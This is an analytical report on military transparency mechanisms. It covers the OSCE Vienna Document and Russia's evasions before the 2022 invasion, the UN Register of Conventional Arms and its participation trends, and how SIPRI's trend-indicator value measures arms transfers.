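Diplomats had already put proposals for lower thresholds on the OSCE's agenda when they adopted the current version of the Vienna Document in 2011. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) reported another attempt a few months later. Neither effort changed the thresholds. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) blames Russia for the lack of any update since 2016. In 2019, Germany and 33 other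 states proposed a package of reforms, which Russia rejected outright.

### The requests for explanation in 2021 and 2022

The document has another procedure that doesn't depend on thresholds. If a state is worried about unusual and unscheduled military activity outside a neighbour's normal bases, it can demand an explanation, as long as the activity is militarily significant. Nonproliferation eLearning sets out the steps:

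1. The worried state sends its request, and all OSCE states receive a copy.
2. The other state has 48 hours to reply.
3. If the reply does not settle the matter, the worried state can call a meeting with the other state within another 48 hours. Other interested states can attend.
4. If that fails too, either of them can have all 57 states convened. They assess the situation and recommend ways to calm it.

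Ukraine had used the procedure in 2014, when Russian troops were massing near its border, but received no detailed information. Inspectors still had some access that year. By October, according to the encyclopaedia article *Vienna Document*, 11 states had taken part in five verification visits in Russia, and 27 had taken part in 19 visits in Ukraine, which did not cover areas outside the government's control.

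Russian forces gathered near Ukraine again in the spring of 2021. According to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*, Russia replied on 9 April that it was not conducting any significant military activity it had to report. Most of the troops later went home, but American intelligence found that they had left much of their equipment behind. The build-up resumed in November.

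By January 2022, foreign officers had lost most of their ways of observing Russian forces near Ukraine up close. The Open Skies Treaty had let its members photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft, and they had used these flights to follow Russian forces near Ukraine in 2014. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia left in December 2021. The next month, Russia also suspended its implementation of the Vienna Document, citing the pandemic.

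On 26 January, Russia did tell the OSCE's military forum about Union Resolve, a joint exercise with Belarus, but claimed that both the troops and the weapons involved were below the threshold for notice, according to the UK government's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*. *The Baltic states activated the risk reduction mechanism of the Vienna Document*, from the Belarusian news site Motolko Help, reported that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had sent Belarus a formal request for an explanation.

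Ukraine then asked Russia directly for the purpose of the activity, its exact location and end date, and the units and equipment taking part, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022) reported that Moscow had until Sunday 13 February to respond. A Ukrainian spokesman told the public broadcaster Suspilne that the answer arrived a few hours late and contained none of the requested information. Russia had also marked the answer as falling outside the Vienna Document procedure.

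Embassy Life published the Russian delegation's account, which was that Ukraine had concentrated its own troops near the Donbas and wanted to divert attention from them. TASS's *Ukraine’s request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless* reported that on 15 February Russia called the request groundless and said it would not attend the consultations because it was not carrying out any unusual activity. Forty-four states met without Russia the next day.

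All the participating states were invited to a joint session on 18 February, and Russia stayed away again. The journal of that session, the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum* (2022), contains Ukraine's count of the forces near its border and in Crimea: between 126,500 and 150,000 troops, more than 1,800 tanks and over 1,700 artillery systems, not counting rocket launchers. The lower troop figure is 14 times the threshold for announcing an exercise. Canada's delegate added that open-source satellite imagery showed more units still arriving, although Russia had claimed that some were returning home.

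*U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* (Carpenter, 2022) put the build-up at 169,000 to 190,000 personnel, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. This was higher than Ukraine's figure, probably in good part because Carpenter, the American ambassador to the OSCE, included internal security units and the Russian-led forces already in eastern Ukraine. The difference hardly mattered, because the build-up was too large to count as a routine exercise under any plausible counting rule.

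Ukraine recommended that Russia pull back its troops, disclose their size and location, and brief the other states regularly. The meeting could not force Russia to do any of this. Russia invaded on 24 February, 13 days after Ukraine's request.

### Participation since the invasion

According to the German Federal Foreign Office, Russia has not taken part in the Vienna Document since March 2022. The Armenian news site Mamul.am reported that on 16 January 2023 Konstantin Gavrilov, then head of the Russian delegation at the military talks in Vienna, wrote to the chair of the OSCE forum that Russia would not provide its annual data for that year. Russia also accused other participants of failing to report their own activities.

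Russia has never declared the Vienna Document a closed subject. In June 2025 the Russian delegation to the OSCE (2025) was still receiving formal reminders about reports it owed, and complained that its accusers overlooked their own failings. That September, Belarus invited all OSCE states to watch its part of another joint exercise with Russia. A Russian statement circulated by the OSCE (2025) said that representatives of 23 states came. In April 2026 the Russian delegation to the OSCE (2026) protested that Western governments were keeping the exchange of military information and the modernisation of the Vienna Document off the forum's agenda, although Russia had itself rejected the 2019 reforms and stopped sending its own data.

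Armenia and Azerbaijan apply the Vienna Document only in part. Most other states, including Germany, still exchange figures and visit each other's units. The German government still describes the commitments as binding on all 57 states, but as of 2026 Russia, whose army the others most want to know about, does not take part in the exchange.

### Failure or warning?

Exchanging information can prevent a war that starts because one side mistakes an exercise for an attack, but it can do very little to stop a government that has decided to attack. The Vienna Document also gave nobody the right to block a deployment. Calling it a failure because a participant launched the largest war in Europe since 1945 therefore seems too harsh. It is fairer to say that the document failed to give early warning, which was its intended job. Governments learned about the build-up from satellites and intelligence,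 and Russia could suspend inspections in the month when they would have been most useful.

A more generous reading is that the procedure did give warning, because Russia's silence was revealing. On 18 February, Canada's delegate asked "what do they have to hide?" if Russia was telling the truth about its withdrawal. The argument has some merit, since a peaceful Russia could have named the units that were going home, and the dates, with little disadvantage to itself. Coe and Vaynman's assumption that states publish whatever they can credibly reveal to their advantage also supports this reading.

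But a refusal to answer suggests a planned attack only if the state would otherwise have answered, and Russia's record made that doubtful. Russia had given Ukraine an empty answer in April 2021 too, and no invasion followed that spring. It had also avoided observers in 2017, and the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond Zapad 2017* notes that Russia did not go on to deploy forces permanently in Belarus, which many analysts had feared.

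Suppose, for illustration, that an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance of an attack, and that a state planning one would always refuse to explain itself. If a peaceful Russia would refuse 80 percent of the time, a refusal should raise the official's estimate only to about 35 percent. If it would refuse just 20 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to 68 percent. Russia's years of evasion had removed most of a refusal's value as a warning. Russia might also have stayed silent because it was bluffing and wanted Ukraine to remain afraid.

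The procedure probably helped diplomacy more than intelligence. Within a week, it had shown dozens of governments that Russia would not answer specific questions, which made Russia's claim that it was holding routine exercises harder to sustain. This was useful, but far less than a government would want from a warning system.

Other governments doubted Russia's exercise figures because Russia decided where one exercise ended and another began, and it had to invite observers only if the total for a single exercise reached the threshold. Satellite images could show that a figure was misleading, but the Vienna Document offered no way to make Russia correct it.

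## The UN Register of Conventional Arms: voluntary public reports

The United Nations asks both the buying and the selling government to report an arms sale to the Register of Conventional Arms, and it publishes both reports. Participation is voluntary and there are no inspections, so the main check on a government that misreports a sale is the other government's report. Under the Vienna Document, by contrast, only the government that holds an exercise counts the troops in it.

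The General Assembly created the Register in December 1991. Iraq had bought large stocks of conventional weapons before it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and governments wanted to notice the next such build-up sooner. The founding resolution was meant to prevent "excessive and destabilizing accumulations of arms" and build confidence between states (quoted in Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022, *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*).

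States now have until 31 May to report their transfers of the previous calendar year. If this rule had applied in 1990, the last figures before the invasion of Kuwait would have covered deliveries up to the end of 1989, which was probably enough to show the scale of Iraq's purchases. It is less clear whether this would have done any good, because the governments that armed Iraq already knew what they had sold and would mainly have learned from the Register what the others were selling.

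### What states report

The Register covers seven categories of weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Fewer Countries Submit Arms Trade Data to UN Register* lists the exports that states had reported for 1998 by early October 1999. China was then boycotting the Register, and Russia's report had not yet come out.

| Category | Exports reported by all countries | Exports reported by the United States |
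|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 792 | 120 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 737 | 441 |
| Large-calibre artillery | 1,277 | 128 |
| Combat aircraft | 282 | 232 |
| Attack helicopters | 53 | 24 |
| Warships | 16 | 6 |
| Missiles and missile launchers | 2,465 | 1,762 |
| Total | 5,622 | 2,713 |

The Register counts a warship and a missile as one item each, so its totals are a poor measure of the size of the arms trade. SIPRI invented its own unit for arms transfers to get around this problem. The Register still has seven categories, although the UN has extended the ones for aircraft and helicopters to include armed drones.

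The UN asks states to report their arms imports and exports. States may also report, as background information, the weapons their armed forces already hold and those they have bought from domestic factories. *China pulls out of Arms Register over Taiwan* (Deen, 1998) reported that the 1998 edition was the first to publish holdings. It covered those of 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and France, but only two developing countries, Brazil and Venezuela. Christine Kucia of the British American Security Information Council complained that most major suppliers gave only a single total for each category or nothing at all. The practice never spread, and of the 69 states that reported in 2024, 15 gave their holdings and five gave their purchases from domestic production, according to UNODA's disarmament yearbook.

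The Register did not originally cover small arms and light weapons, such as rifles, machine guns and portable anti-tank missiles. Many African governments did not participate in the 1990s because it omitted the weapons that concerned them most. The UN has invited states to report small arms since 2003. In 2016, a group of government experts came up with the "seven plus one" formula, under which states "in a position to do so" report small arms alongside the seven categories.

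The request for data on small arms is weaker than the one for tanks, but more states now respond to it. In 2024, 56 states gave data on small arms, while 35 listed exports of major weapons and 32 listed imports. Holtom and colleagues point out that almost every country regularly buys or sells small arms, whereas many go years without importing a tank.

### Two reports of the same sale

A reader can learn about a sale from the exporter, the importer or both. All of the examples in this table come from the reports for 1998:

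| Who reported the sale | Example | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter and importer | American missiles for South Korea | Two figures to compare |
| Importer only | 232 Chinese tanks for Bangladesh | A sale by a country that was boycotting the Register |
| Exporter only | 416 British cruise missiles for the United Arab Emirates | A purchase by a country that did not report |
| Neither | Any Chinese sale to a country that did not report | Nothing |

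A state that refuses to report can therefore keep a sale out of the Register only if the other party does not report it either. This is a strength of the design. Comparing the two parties' figures has worked much less well.

South Korea reported importing 530 missile systems from the United States in 1998, but the United States reported exporting 27 missiles to South Korea. The two countries are allies, and neither had an obvious reason to hide the sales from the other. The difference of 503 equals 29 percent of all the missiles and launchers that the United States reported exporting that year, and 9 percent of the weapons of all kinds that all countries reported exporting.

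The Arms Control Association attributes many such mismatches to differences in national accounting. Some governments record an export when the weapon leaves the country, and others when it changes owner. If 500 missiles left an American port in December 1997 and South Korea recorded their arrival in January 1998, the United States would have reported them for 1997 and South Korea for 1998, each following its own rules. A researcher could test this explanation by adding up several years of reports from each country. A gap due to timing should mostly disappear, but one due to disagreement about what counts as a missile system will remain.

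In the same year's reports, Poland and Bulgaria disagreed over what to count. Poland ranked as the world's second-largest exporter with 1,018 artillery items, all in one shipment of 18 mortars and 1,000 mortar rounds to the Congo. Without the rounds, the world total for artillery exports falls from 1,277 to 277. Poland had imported the whole consignment from Bulgaria, but Bulgaria reported only 140 exports of all kinds, presumably because it did not count ammunition as artillery.

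The CFE Treaty had a committee where governments could argue about differences in reporting, and a list of models that settled many of the arguments in advance. UNODA's database displays whatever states submit through the online form. Little of the export data matched the import data in 1998 or earlier years, so a mismatch was weak evidence of concealment. A government hiding 500 missiles could have relied on others to attribute the mismatch to different bookkeeping.

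### The tanks that went to Kenya

In 2008, pirates seized a ship carrying new military equipment from Ukraine to Kenya. Shortly before, Ukraine had reported in its 2007 submission to the Register that it had delivered tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya. Journalists and arms specialists working with the UN found that at least some of the weapons supplied to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan, then part of Sudan.

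Ukraine's entry named Kenya as the buyer but did not name the final user, so it may have been correct and still have misled anyone who took it at face value. It was useful because it put a government on record about the earlier deliveries. Investigators no longer had to prove that Kenya had received tanks before the hijacking, and could instead ask where those tanks were. Holtom and colleagues write that governments used the entry in confidential talks, and that it also allowed a public debate about Kenya's part in the trade, which was possible only because anyone could read the entry.

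This is the best-known success of its kind, and luck played a large part in it. Ukraine had reported the deliveries voluntarily, and few people would have had a reason to look them up without the pirates.

The entry was also useful because a consignment of tanks is easy to trace. Other entries are too vague to be used this way. China and Russia have always reported only the number of weapons in each category, without naming the model. For example, Russia reported delivering 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 but did not identify them. Vietnam's neighbours would react very differently to 12 modern heavy fighters than to 12 light attack aircraft. Belarus reported four aircraft for Serbia in the same year and identified them as MiG-29s.

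Exporters with a better reporting record also withhold data when a customer is at war. A full list of the weapons sent to Ukraine would give Russia some information about what Ukrainian troops could do. In 2022 Germany at first withheld the details of its deliveries, then began to publish them on a government website. By that autumn, France, Japan, Portugal and Spain had announced plans to help but had not officially published specific data on their deliveries. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the security cost of disclosure had risen, and it would have fallen on Ukraine rather than on the exporters.

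### The dispute over Taiwan

China reported to the Register in its early years. In 1996 the United States began to include its arms deliveries to Taiwan in its annual report. China protested each time, but the United States kept listing them. In early November 1998, shortly after the UN published the reports for 1997, China withdrew. It said it would not return unless the United States left Taiwan out of its reports.

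The latest American report had listed these deliveries to Taiwan:

- 60 F-16 fighter aircraft
- 30 M-60 tanks
- nine AH-1 attack helicopters
- 248 AIM-7 missiles and missile launchers.

China objected to the naming of Taiwan as a recipient, regardless of whether the reported number of F-16s was correct. Its representative Li Changhe told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the Register covered transfers between sovereign states and that Taiwan was a province of China. He said that listing Taiwan as a buyer was therefore "a violation of China's sovereignty" and interference in its internal affairs, and that it had politicised the Register.

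The United States insisted on including all its weapons transfers to Taiwan, as Deen reported. There is a good case for this practice whatever one thinks about Taiwan's status, because the Assembly wanted to expose build-ups that might destabilise a region, and 60 fighters delivered in one year to an island that China claims are as relevant to that purpose as anything in the Register. China could reply that a voluntary system works only if governments are willing to use it, and that no government will contribute to a document that it thinks contradicts its borders.

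The United States did not immediately stop listing arms exports to Taiwan. Its report for 1998, the first after China's withdrawal, included 355 such weapons. China stayed out of the Register for most of a decade, and its sales in that period appeared only when the buyer reported them, as Bangladesh did.

The only detailed account of how the dispute ended comes from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its *UN Register of Conventional Arms* (2011) says that an unnamed "particular member state" had acted against the spirit of the Assembly's resolutions and forced China to suspend its reports. That state later stopped what the ministry calls an "erroneous practice", and China has reported its imports and exports again since 2007.

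The settlement brought back the reports of one of the world's largest arms exporters. In return, American weapons for Taiwan disappeared from the Register, and Taiwan could not report them itself because it is not a UN member. A similar dispute had arisen under the CFE Treaty over the Soviet Union's naval divisions, where the parties agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether the divisions should be counted. NATO won that dispute because it could refuse to ratify the treaty, while in the Register the government that was prepared to stop participating had the stronger position.

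### Why the number of reports fell

Counts of participation are confusing because some sources go by the year of the transfer and others by the year of the report. A report filed in 2024 covers transfers in 2023. States also report late, so the count for a given year keeps growing. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation for the secretariat of the Arms Trade Treaty, gives participation as of 23 August 2026, here counted as the reports in the Register's database plus those on UNODA's website.

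| Year of transfers | Earlier counts | Count in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 124 | – |
| 2021 | 37 to 41 | 65 |
| 2022 | 74 | 79 |
| 2023 | 65 to 71 | 72 |
| 2024 | 75 | 76 |
| 2025 | – | 72 |

*The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counted 40 reports to the Register at the end of August 2022 and warned that this would be the lowest level in 30 years if the number did not change. Another 25 reports for that year have since appeared. UNODA's figures for 2024 are inconsistent. Its yearbook gives 65 reports in one place and 69 in another, while a note it sent to governments (UNODA, 2026) gives 71 for 2024 and 75 for 2025.

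Even counting the late reports, participation is a little over half of what it was in 2001. Most of the decline is among countries with no transfers to report, which can submit a "nil return" saying so. Nil returns made up an average of 59 percent of all reports in 2000–2003, but only 10 percent for 2020.

If the average nil-return rate of 59 percent held for 2001, about 73 of the 124 reports were nil returns and 51 listed weapons. In 2024, eight of the 69 reports were nil returns, leaving 61. The comparison is rough because some of those 61 states probably reported only small arms, which the UN did not yet ask for in 2001. But there is no sign in these figures that many states with an arms trade to report have stopped reporting.

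If a country doesn't file even a nil return, nobody can tell whether it bought nothing, wants to hide what it bought or has nobody to fill in the form. The experts who reviewed the Register in 2022 thought many reports were missing because governments lacked the staff to write them. They also blamed the growing number of other reports governments have to write, and found that some governments saw no connection between the Register and their main security worries, such as terrorism and organised crime.

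The UN has tried to reduce the work of reporting by letting states that do not plan to import or export any major weapons file a rolling nil return, which is valid for three years. This is easier for a small foreign ministry, but the return then describes the state's plans instead of its past transfers.

Reports forwarded from the Arms Trade Treaty have helped more. The treaty sets common standards for arms exports and obliges its members to report their imports and exports every year, in categories largely taken from the Register. In 2021, its members agreed that a government could tick a box on the treaty's reporting form to let the secretariat forward its report to the UN. By August 2026, 70 treaty reports for 2025 had arrived, 41 of them with permission to forward. Some of these countries would have reported to the Register anyway. In the first year of the scheme, 18 governments ticked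 the box, and about 11 of them were already in the UN's figures.

The treaty also shows that a legal duty to report can raise participation. Of the 115 members that owed a report for 2025, 61 percent had submitted one, compared with about 37 percent of UN members that had reported to the Register. Even so, 61 percent is low for a binding obligation. Treaty members can also make their reports available only to other members, which the Register does not allow. Nijs shows that the share of restricted reports rose from 8 percent for 2015 to 35 percent for 2020 and was 30 percent for 2025. Some governments are evidently willing to tell each other what they buy but do not want the public to know.

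Participation has always varied by region. Arab states typically boycotted the Register in the 1990s because it left out weapons of mass destruction. An Egyptian delegate, Maged Abdelaziz, argued in 1998 that only an expanded Register could serve transparency. Israel and Iran were the only Middle Eastern states to report for 1998. In 2024, Western European and allied countries filed 26 of the 69 reports, African states filed eight, and Asian and Pacific states filed seven.

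UNODA estimates that the Register still covers around 90 percent of the arms trade by volume, which is possible because a few countries sell most of the weapons. According to SIPRI, the five largest exporters accounted for 75 percent of the volume in 2012–2021 and the top 20 for 98 percent. Many of these exporters have to disclose their exports under national law anyway. But the coverage depends on a handful of governments, and losing one large exporter's report would reduce it more than losing 50 nil returns.

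### Should importers have to disclose more than producers?

Suppose one country buys 100 tanks abroad and its rival builds 100 tanks at home. The UN asks the buyer to report its tanks, and the seller may report them even if the buyer refuses. The rival can leave its tanks out because reporting domestic procurement is optional. Countries without an arms industry can reasonably complain that the Register reveals more about their armies than about those of countries that make their own weapons.

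Producers can report their domestic purchases to the Register, but hardly any do. Four states did so for 2021 and five in 2024. A stronger defence of the Register is that the big producers are also the big exporters and have become far more open about their sales. All of the top 20 exporters of 2012–2021 have published export data through the Register or the treaty, and UNIDIR notes that only a handful of them did so 30 years earlier. But export data don't show a country's neighbours which weapons it keeps for itself.

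Holtom and Mensah, who advised the 2022 expert group and wrote UNIDIR's article, doubt that equal treatment would bring many countries back, because the main obstacle is a lack of staff and procedures. They still support it, arguing that the Register would then show more accurately how states arm themselves. Every expert group since 1994 has discussed the question, but only the 2022 group has recommended a change, which was a standard form for states that choose to report domestic procurement.

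Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests why governments have resisted reporting domestically produced weapons. At least one foreign government already knows about every import, so the importer reveals less by publishing it. Foreign governments may not know about a tank that goes from a domestic factory to a domestic barracks, so reporting it could reveal a secret. This asymmetry is unfair to importers, but it probably made the Register acceptable to the major powers.

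The gap is also likely to grow because more countries now buy a licence and assemble weapons themselves instead of importing them complete. Governments do not report these weapons as international transfers, so a country can keep its purchases out of the requested part of the Register by moving final assembly to its own territory.

### The 2025 review and the American withdrawal

A new group of 19 government experts held its first session in New York in December 2024, under Jimena Schiaffino of Argentina, and planned to meet twice more in the first half of 2025. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/28, which adapts the scope of the Register in line with the recommendations in the Secretary-General's 2025 report. The resolution keeps two long-standing compromises, the "seven plus one" formula for small arms and the request for data on holdings and domestic procurement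 only from states in a position to provide them.

Five weeks later, the United States, the largest exporter, announced that it was leaving the Register. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. The order, published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the Register of Conventional Arms. It describes all of these bodies as contrary to American interests and gives no separate reason for any of them.

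*United States Withdraws from United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, a statement by the National Association for Gun Rights, welcomed the withdrawal as a blow to UN efforts to impose gun control on Americans. It said that participating countries had to submit detailed reports that included civilian firearms. Reporting is in fact voluntary, and the request for data on small arms is weaker still. The association is an American lobby group that campaigns against gun control, and its statement is not evidence of the administration's motives.

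The order defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. Because the Register has no membership to give up, withdrawing from it presumably means no longer sending the annual report. A later president could reverse the decision by sending one.

It is not clear whether the United States reported by the deadline of 31 May 2026, and the August count of 72 reports gives only totals. A missing US report would barely change that count but would have a much larger effect on the register's contents. The United States accounted for nearly half of the weapons that states reported exporting for 1998 and was one of only five countries that reported any exports to the Middle East that year. If it has stopped reporting, its sales will appear only where the buyers report them, and many of its Middle Eastern buyers have not done so in the past.

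The Register's figures were most credible when a large exporter named the buyer and the model, because the buyer or an outside investigator could then dispute the report. The figures were doubtful when buyer and seller disagreed, since neither had to explain the difference. Missing reports were even harder to interpret, because a state might have had no arms trade, lacked staff or withheld its report in protest.

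## SIPRI's trend-indicator value: one unit for dissimilar weapons

SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, keeps its own record of the arms trade, so the American decision to leave the UN Register does not by itself hide American arms exports. SIPRI also publishes sooner than the Register. It released its data for 2025 on 9 March 2026, along with a summary, *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). Governments had until the end of May to send the UN their reports for the same year.

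SIPRI measures the volume of arms transfers in its own unit, the trend-indicator value (TIV), which lets it add up weapons as different as frigates, missiles and second-hand tanks. The TIV is based on what the weapons cost to produce and what they can do, not on the price the buyer paid.

### A Swedish institute that uses public sources

In 1964 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, suggested founding a peace research institute to commemorate Sweden's 150 years without war. A commission chaired by Alva Myrdal recommended that the institute concentrate on armaments and arms control, according to SIPRI's own account. The Swedish parliament approved the plan in 1966.

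SIPRI depends financially on Sweden, although it describes itself as independent. The Swedish government adopted its statutes and provides a substantial part of its income through an annual grant, according to ReliefWeb's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute*. SIPRI's annual report for 2024 shows that the foreign ministry cut SIPRI's strategic funding from 32.5 million kronor in 2022 to 20 million in 2023. In 2025 the government gave it an extra 14 million, according to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government to increase support to peace and security research* (2025). SIPRI's other donors in 2023 included the Swiss foreign ministry, the American aid agency USAID and, with a much smaller grant, Taiwan's defence ministry.

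A Russian or Chinese official who disliked a SIPRI figure could easily use this list to dismiss it. The governing board might not reassure him much either. Its eight members in 2026 come from Ghana, Singapore, Egypt and India as well as Europe and the United States, but none are from Russia or China, though the board had a Russian member in 2012.

SIPRI's best answer to such suspicions is that it uses only open sources, which anyone can look up. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* lists specialist magazines such as Jane's Defence Weekly, newspapers, official publications and the UN Register as its most-used sources. These sources often conflict on how many weapons a country has ordered, or even which type. SIPRI's researchers then make what they call a cautious estimate and put uncertain numbers in brackets. If they can't establish who sent a weapon, they record the supplier as unknown, as they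 did for four artillery pieces that reached the Rapid Support Forces, one of the two sides in Sudan's civil war.

Researchers outside SIPRI can now check much of this work because the arms transfers database is free to use and lists individual deals. SIPRI also gives an address for reporting errors. SIPRI's policy in 1995 was not to release its entire data sets, although it considered individual requests, as George, Anthony and Skons explained in an early guide to its methods.

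SIPRI also revises its past figures. If it learns that it missed a delivery in 1987, it corrects the 1987 figure, and if it changes how it values weapons, it recalculates the whole series, which begins in 1950. SIPRI (2024) told users that the new release replaced all the arms transfer data SIPRI had previously published. A user who compares a total from an old yearbook with one from the current database may therefore be measuring a revision instead of a change in the arms trade.

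Unlike the Register, an outside institute can also list a sale without any government's consent. American weapons for Taiwan disappeared from the Register when China returned to it. SIPRI still lists them, and in its data Taiwan was the 16th-largest recipient of American arms in 2021–25.

### Why not add up the prices?

Money is hard to use as a common unit for weapons as different as a frigate and a missile, because much of the financial data is missing or means different things in different countries. There is no agreed definition of "arms". Some governments publish the value of the weapons they delivered, others publish the value of the licences they issued, and China publishes no total.

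SIPRI's *Financial value of the global arms trade* tries to estimate the financial total anyway. It uses delivery figures where governments publish them. For countries that publish only the value of their orders, it uses the full value, and for those that publish only the value of their licences, it uses half. It doubles Canada's figure because Canada leaves out exports to the United States, which it says make up more than half of its total. The estimate for 2022 was at least $138 billion, and SIPRI thinks the true figure is probably higher.

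Better bookkeeping would not solve the problem, because a weapon's price may be a poor measure of the weapon itself. Holtom, Bromley and Simmel (2012), in *Measuring International Arms Transfers*, give the example of 146 used Marder infantry fighting vehicles that Germany agreed to supply to Chile for a reported $9.5 million. That is about $65,000 each for an armoured vehicle with a turret. In another deal, the United States paid $3 billion for 345 light helicopters built under a German licence, but $2 billion was for 20 years of support.

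SIPRI values the Marders at 102 million TIV in total, about the same as 46 of the helicopters. Even without the support contract, 46 helicopters would have cost around $133 million, 14 times what Chile paid for the Marders. Chile probably got a bargain, but the low price gave its neighbours no good reason to worry less about the vehicles.

Gifts distort prices even more. According to SIPRI (2026), Ukraine received more major arms than any other country in 2021–25, most of them as aid. If SIPRI measured the trade by what recipients paid, the flow of weapons to Ukraine would seem quite small.

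### How SIPRI values a delivery

SIPRI starts with a core set of weapons whose unit production costs it knows. It values every other weapon by comparing it with the core weapons on size and performance (weight, speed, range and payload), engine, electronics, armament, materials and year of production. Similar weapons get similar values, whichever country makes them.

The value of a delivery is then:

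TIV = number of items × value of one new item × condition factor

The condition factor is 1 for new weapons, 0.66 for used weapons that the supplier has significantly refurbished or modified, and 0.4 for other weapons that have served in another country's forces.

In 2025, France delivered four used Rafale fighters to Croatia. SIPRI values a new Rafale at 55 million TIV, so a used one is worth 0.4 × 55 = 22 million, and four are worth 88 million. Four new ones would have counted for 220 million. The table shows the same calculation for other kinds of transfer. All the deliveries are from 2025 except the German tanks, which Singapore received in 2011.

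| Delivery | Items | Value of one new item (million TIV) | Condition factor | Total (million TIV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New F-15 fighters, United States to Qatar | 6 | 75 | 1 | 450 |
| Used Rafale fighters, France to Croatia | 4 | 55 | 0.4 | 88 |
| Refurbished Leopard 2A4 tanks, Germany to Singapore | 59 | 4 | 0.66 | 155.8 |
| Aircraft engines, Britain to the United Arab Emirates | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
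| K-9 howitzers built in Australia under a South Korean licence | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 9 |

The engines are in the table because they went into tanker aircraft that the Emirates had bought from France. SIPRI counts engines, radars and some other major components separately if they come from a different supplier than the aircraft, ship or vehicle. When several countries build a weapon together, SIPRI credits the country that does the final assembly, so a partner that made part of the airframe gets no credit.

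Although the howitzers never crossed a border as complete weapons, SIPRI counts them as South Korean exports because Australia could build them only with a South Korean company's permission. SIPRI's data therefore include locally assembled weapons that the UN Register misses.

Adding up the deliveries gives a total for each country and year, but annual totals fluctuate widely. Germany's exports fell from 2.5 billion TIV in 2010 to 1.2 billion in 2011, and its share of the world total fell from 10 to 4 percent. Delivering a few ships in December instead of January can have a large effect, so SIPRI mostly publishes totals for five-year periods. As a result, sudden changes show up late. An analyst quoted by Inter Press Service (2026) pointed out that the data published in March could not cover arms transfers linked to that year's American and Israeli attacks on Iran.

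### What the total means

SIPRI recommends using the TIV to follow trends over time and to work out a country's share of exports or imports. It warns against comparing TIVs with military budgets, GDP or sales figures.

Many people do so anyway, partly because the numbers look like money. *Global arms transfers since the end of the Cold War, 1992-2016* (Kuek Ser 2017), a graphic for the American broadcaster PRI, described the unit as US dollars at constant 1990 prices, as does IndexMundi's *Arms exports (SIPRI trend indicator values)*. The Inter Press Service article reported the American share of Israel's arms imports, 68 percent by volume, as a share of their "value". SIPRI has struggled with this for decades, and its 1995 guide mentioned that people had misinterpreted its data.

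A TIV total doesn't show what the weapons would achieve in battle either. Six F-15s have the same TIV as 100 K-9 howitzers, but an army trying to hold a front line might well prefer the howitzers. In an extreme case described in SIPRI's yearbook, Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases on 1 June 2025 with more than 100 drones that it had smuggled into Russia over several months. The attack reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including around a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Any unit based on production costs would presumably rate the drones far below the bombers. Adding up the value of whole armies in this way raises further problems, because training and supplies then matter too.

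### Germany's five different totals for 2011

Holtom and his co-authors compared SIPRI's estimate of German arms exports in 2011 with figures from the German government and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises the US Congress.

| Source | What it measured | Total | Germany's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | Major arms delivered | 1.2 billion TIV | 5th |
| CRS | Value of arms and related services delivered | $1.6 billion | 6th |
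| CRS | Value of new export agreements | $100 million | 7th |
| German government | Value of "war weapons" delivered | $1.65 billion | – |
| German government | Value of individual export licences for all military equipment | $6.9 billion | – |

Britain ranked below Germany by SIPRI's measure but above it by the financial value of deliveries. The rankings had differed more in earlier years. In 2009 Germany ranked third in the world by SIPRI's measure but sixth by governments' own financial data.

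Some of this difference comes from the TIV, because cheap surplus vehicles like Chile's Marders add more to a country's export volume than to its export income. Some also comes from the official data, which make Germany look like a smaller exporter than it is because its delivery figures cover only "war weapons", while other governments report a wider range of equipment. Whether Germany is better ranked third or sixth in 2009 depends on the question being asked. SIPRI's rank is the better guide to the effect on other countries' armed forces, while the financial data, though poor, are more relevant to the importance of the arms industry to the German economy.

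The first, second and fourth totals in the table are similar, which Holtom and colleagues call pure coincidence. This similarity has probably encouraged more people to read TIVs as dollars.

The CRS can make mistakes even though it is believed to use classified American information, which ought to give it an advantage over researchers who rely on newspapers. In 2007 it put Germany's 2006 export agreements with developing countries at $1.9 billion, based on submarine deals with Brazil and Israel, but public reports valued those two deals at about $2.6 billion. An outsider could find this mistake only because the CRS had named the deals. For its 2011 figures, it gave no breakdown showing which German deliveries it had counted.

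### The arms trade in 2021–25

The volume of arms transfers in 2021–25 was 9.2 percent higher than in 2016–20 and the highest in any five-year period since the end of the Cold War. Five countries supplied 70 percent of the 2021–25 volume.

| Exporter | Share of world exports, 2016–20 | Share, 2021–25 | Change in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36% | 42% | +27% |
| France | 8.8% | 9.8% | +21% |
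| Russia | 21% | 6.8% | −64% |
| Germany | 5.4% | 5.7% | +15% |
| China | 5.5% | 5.6% | +11% |

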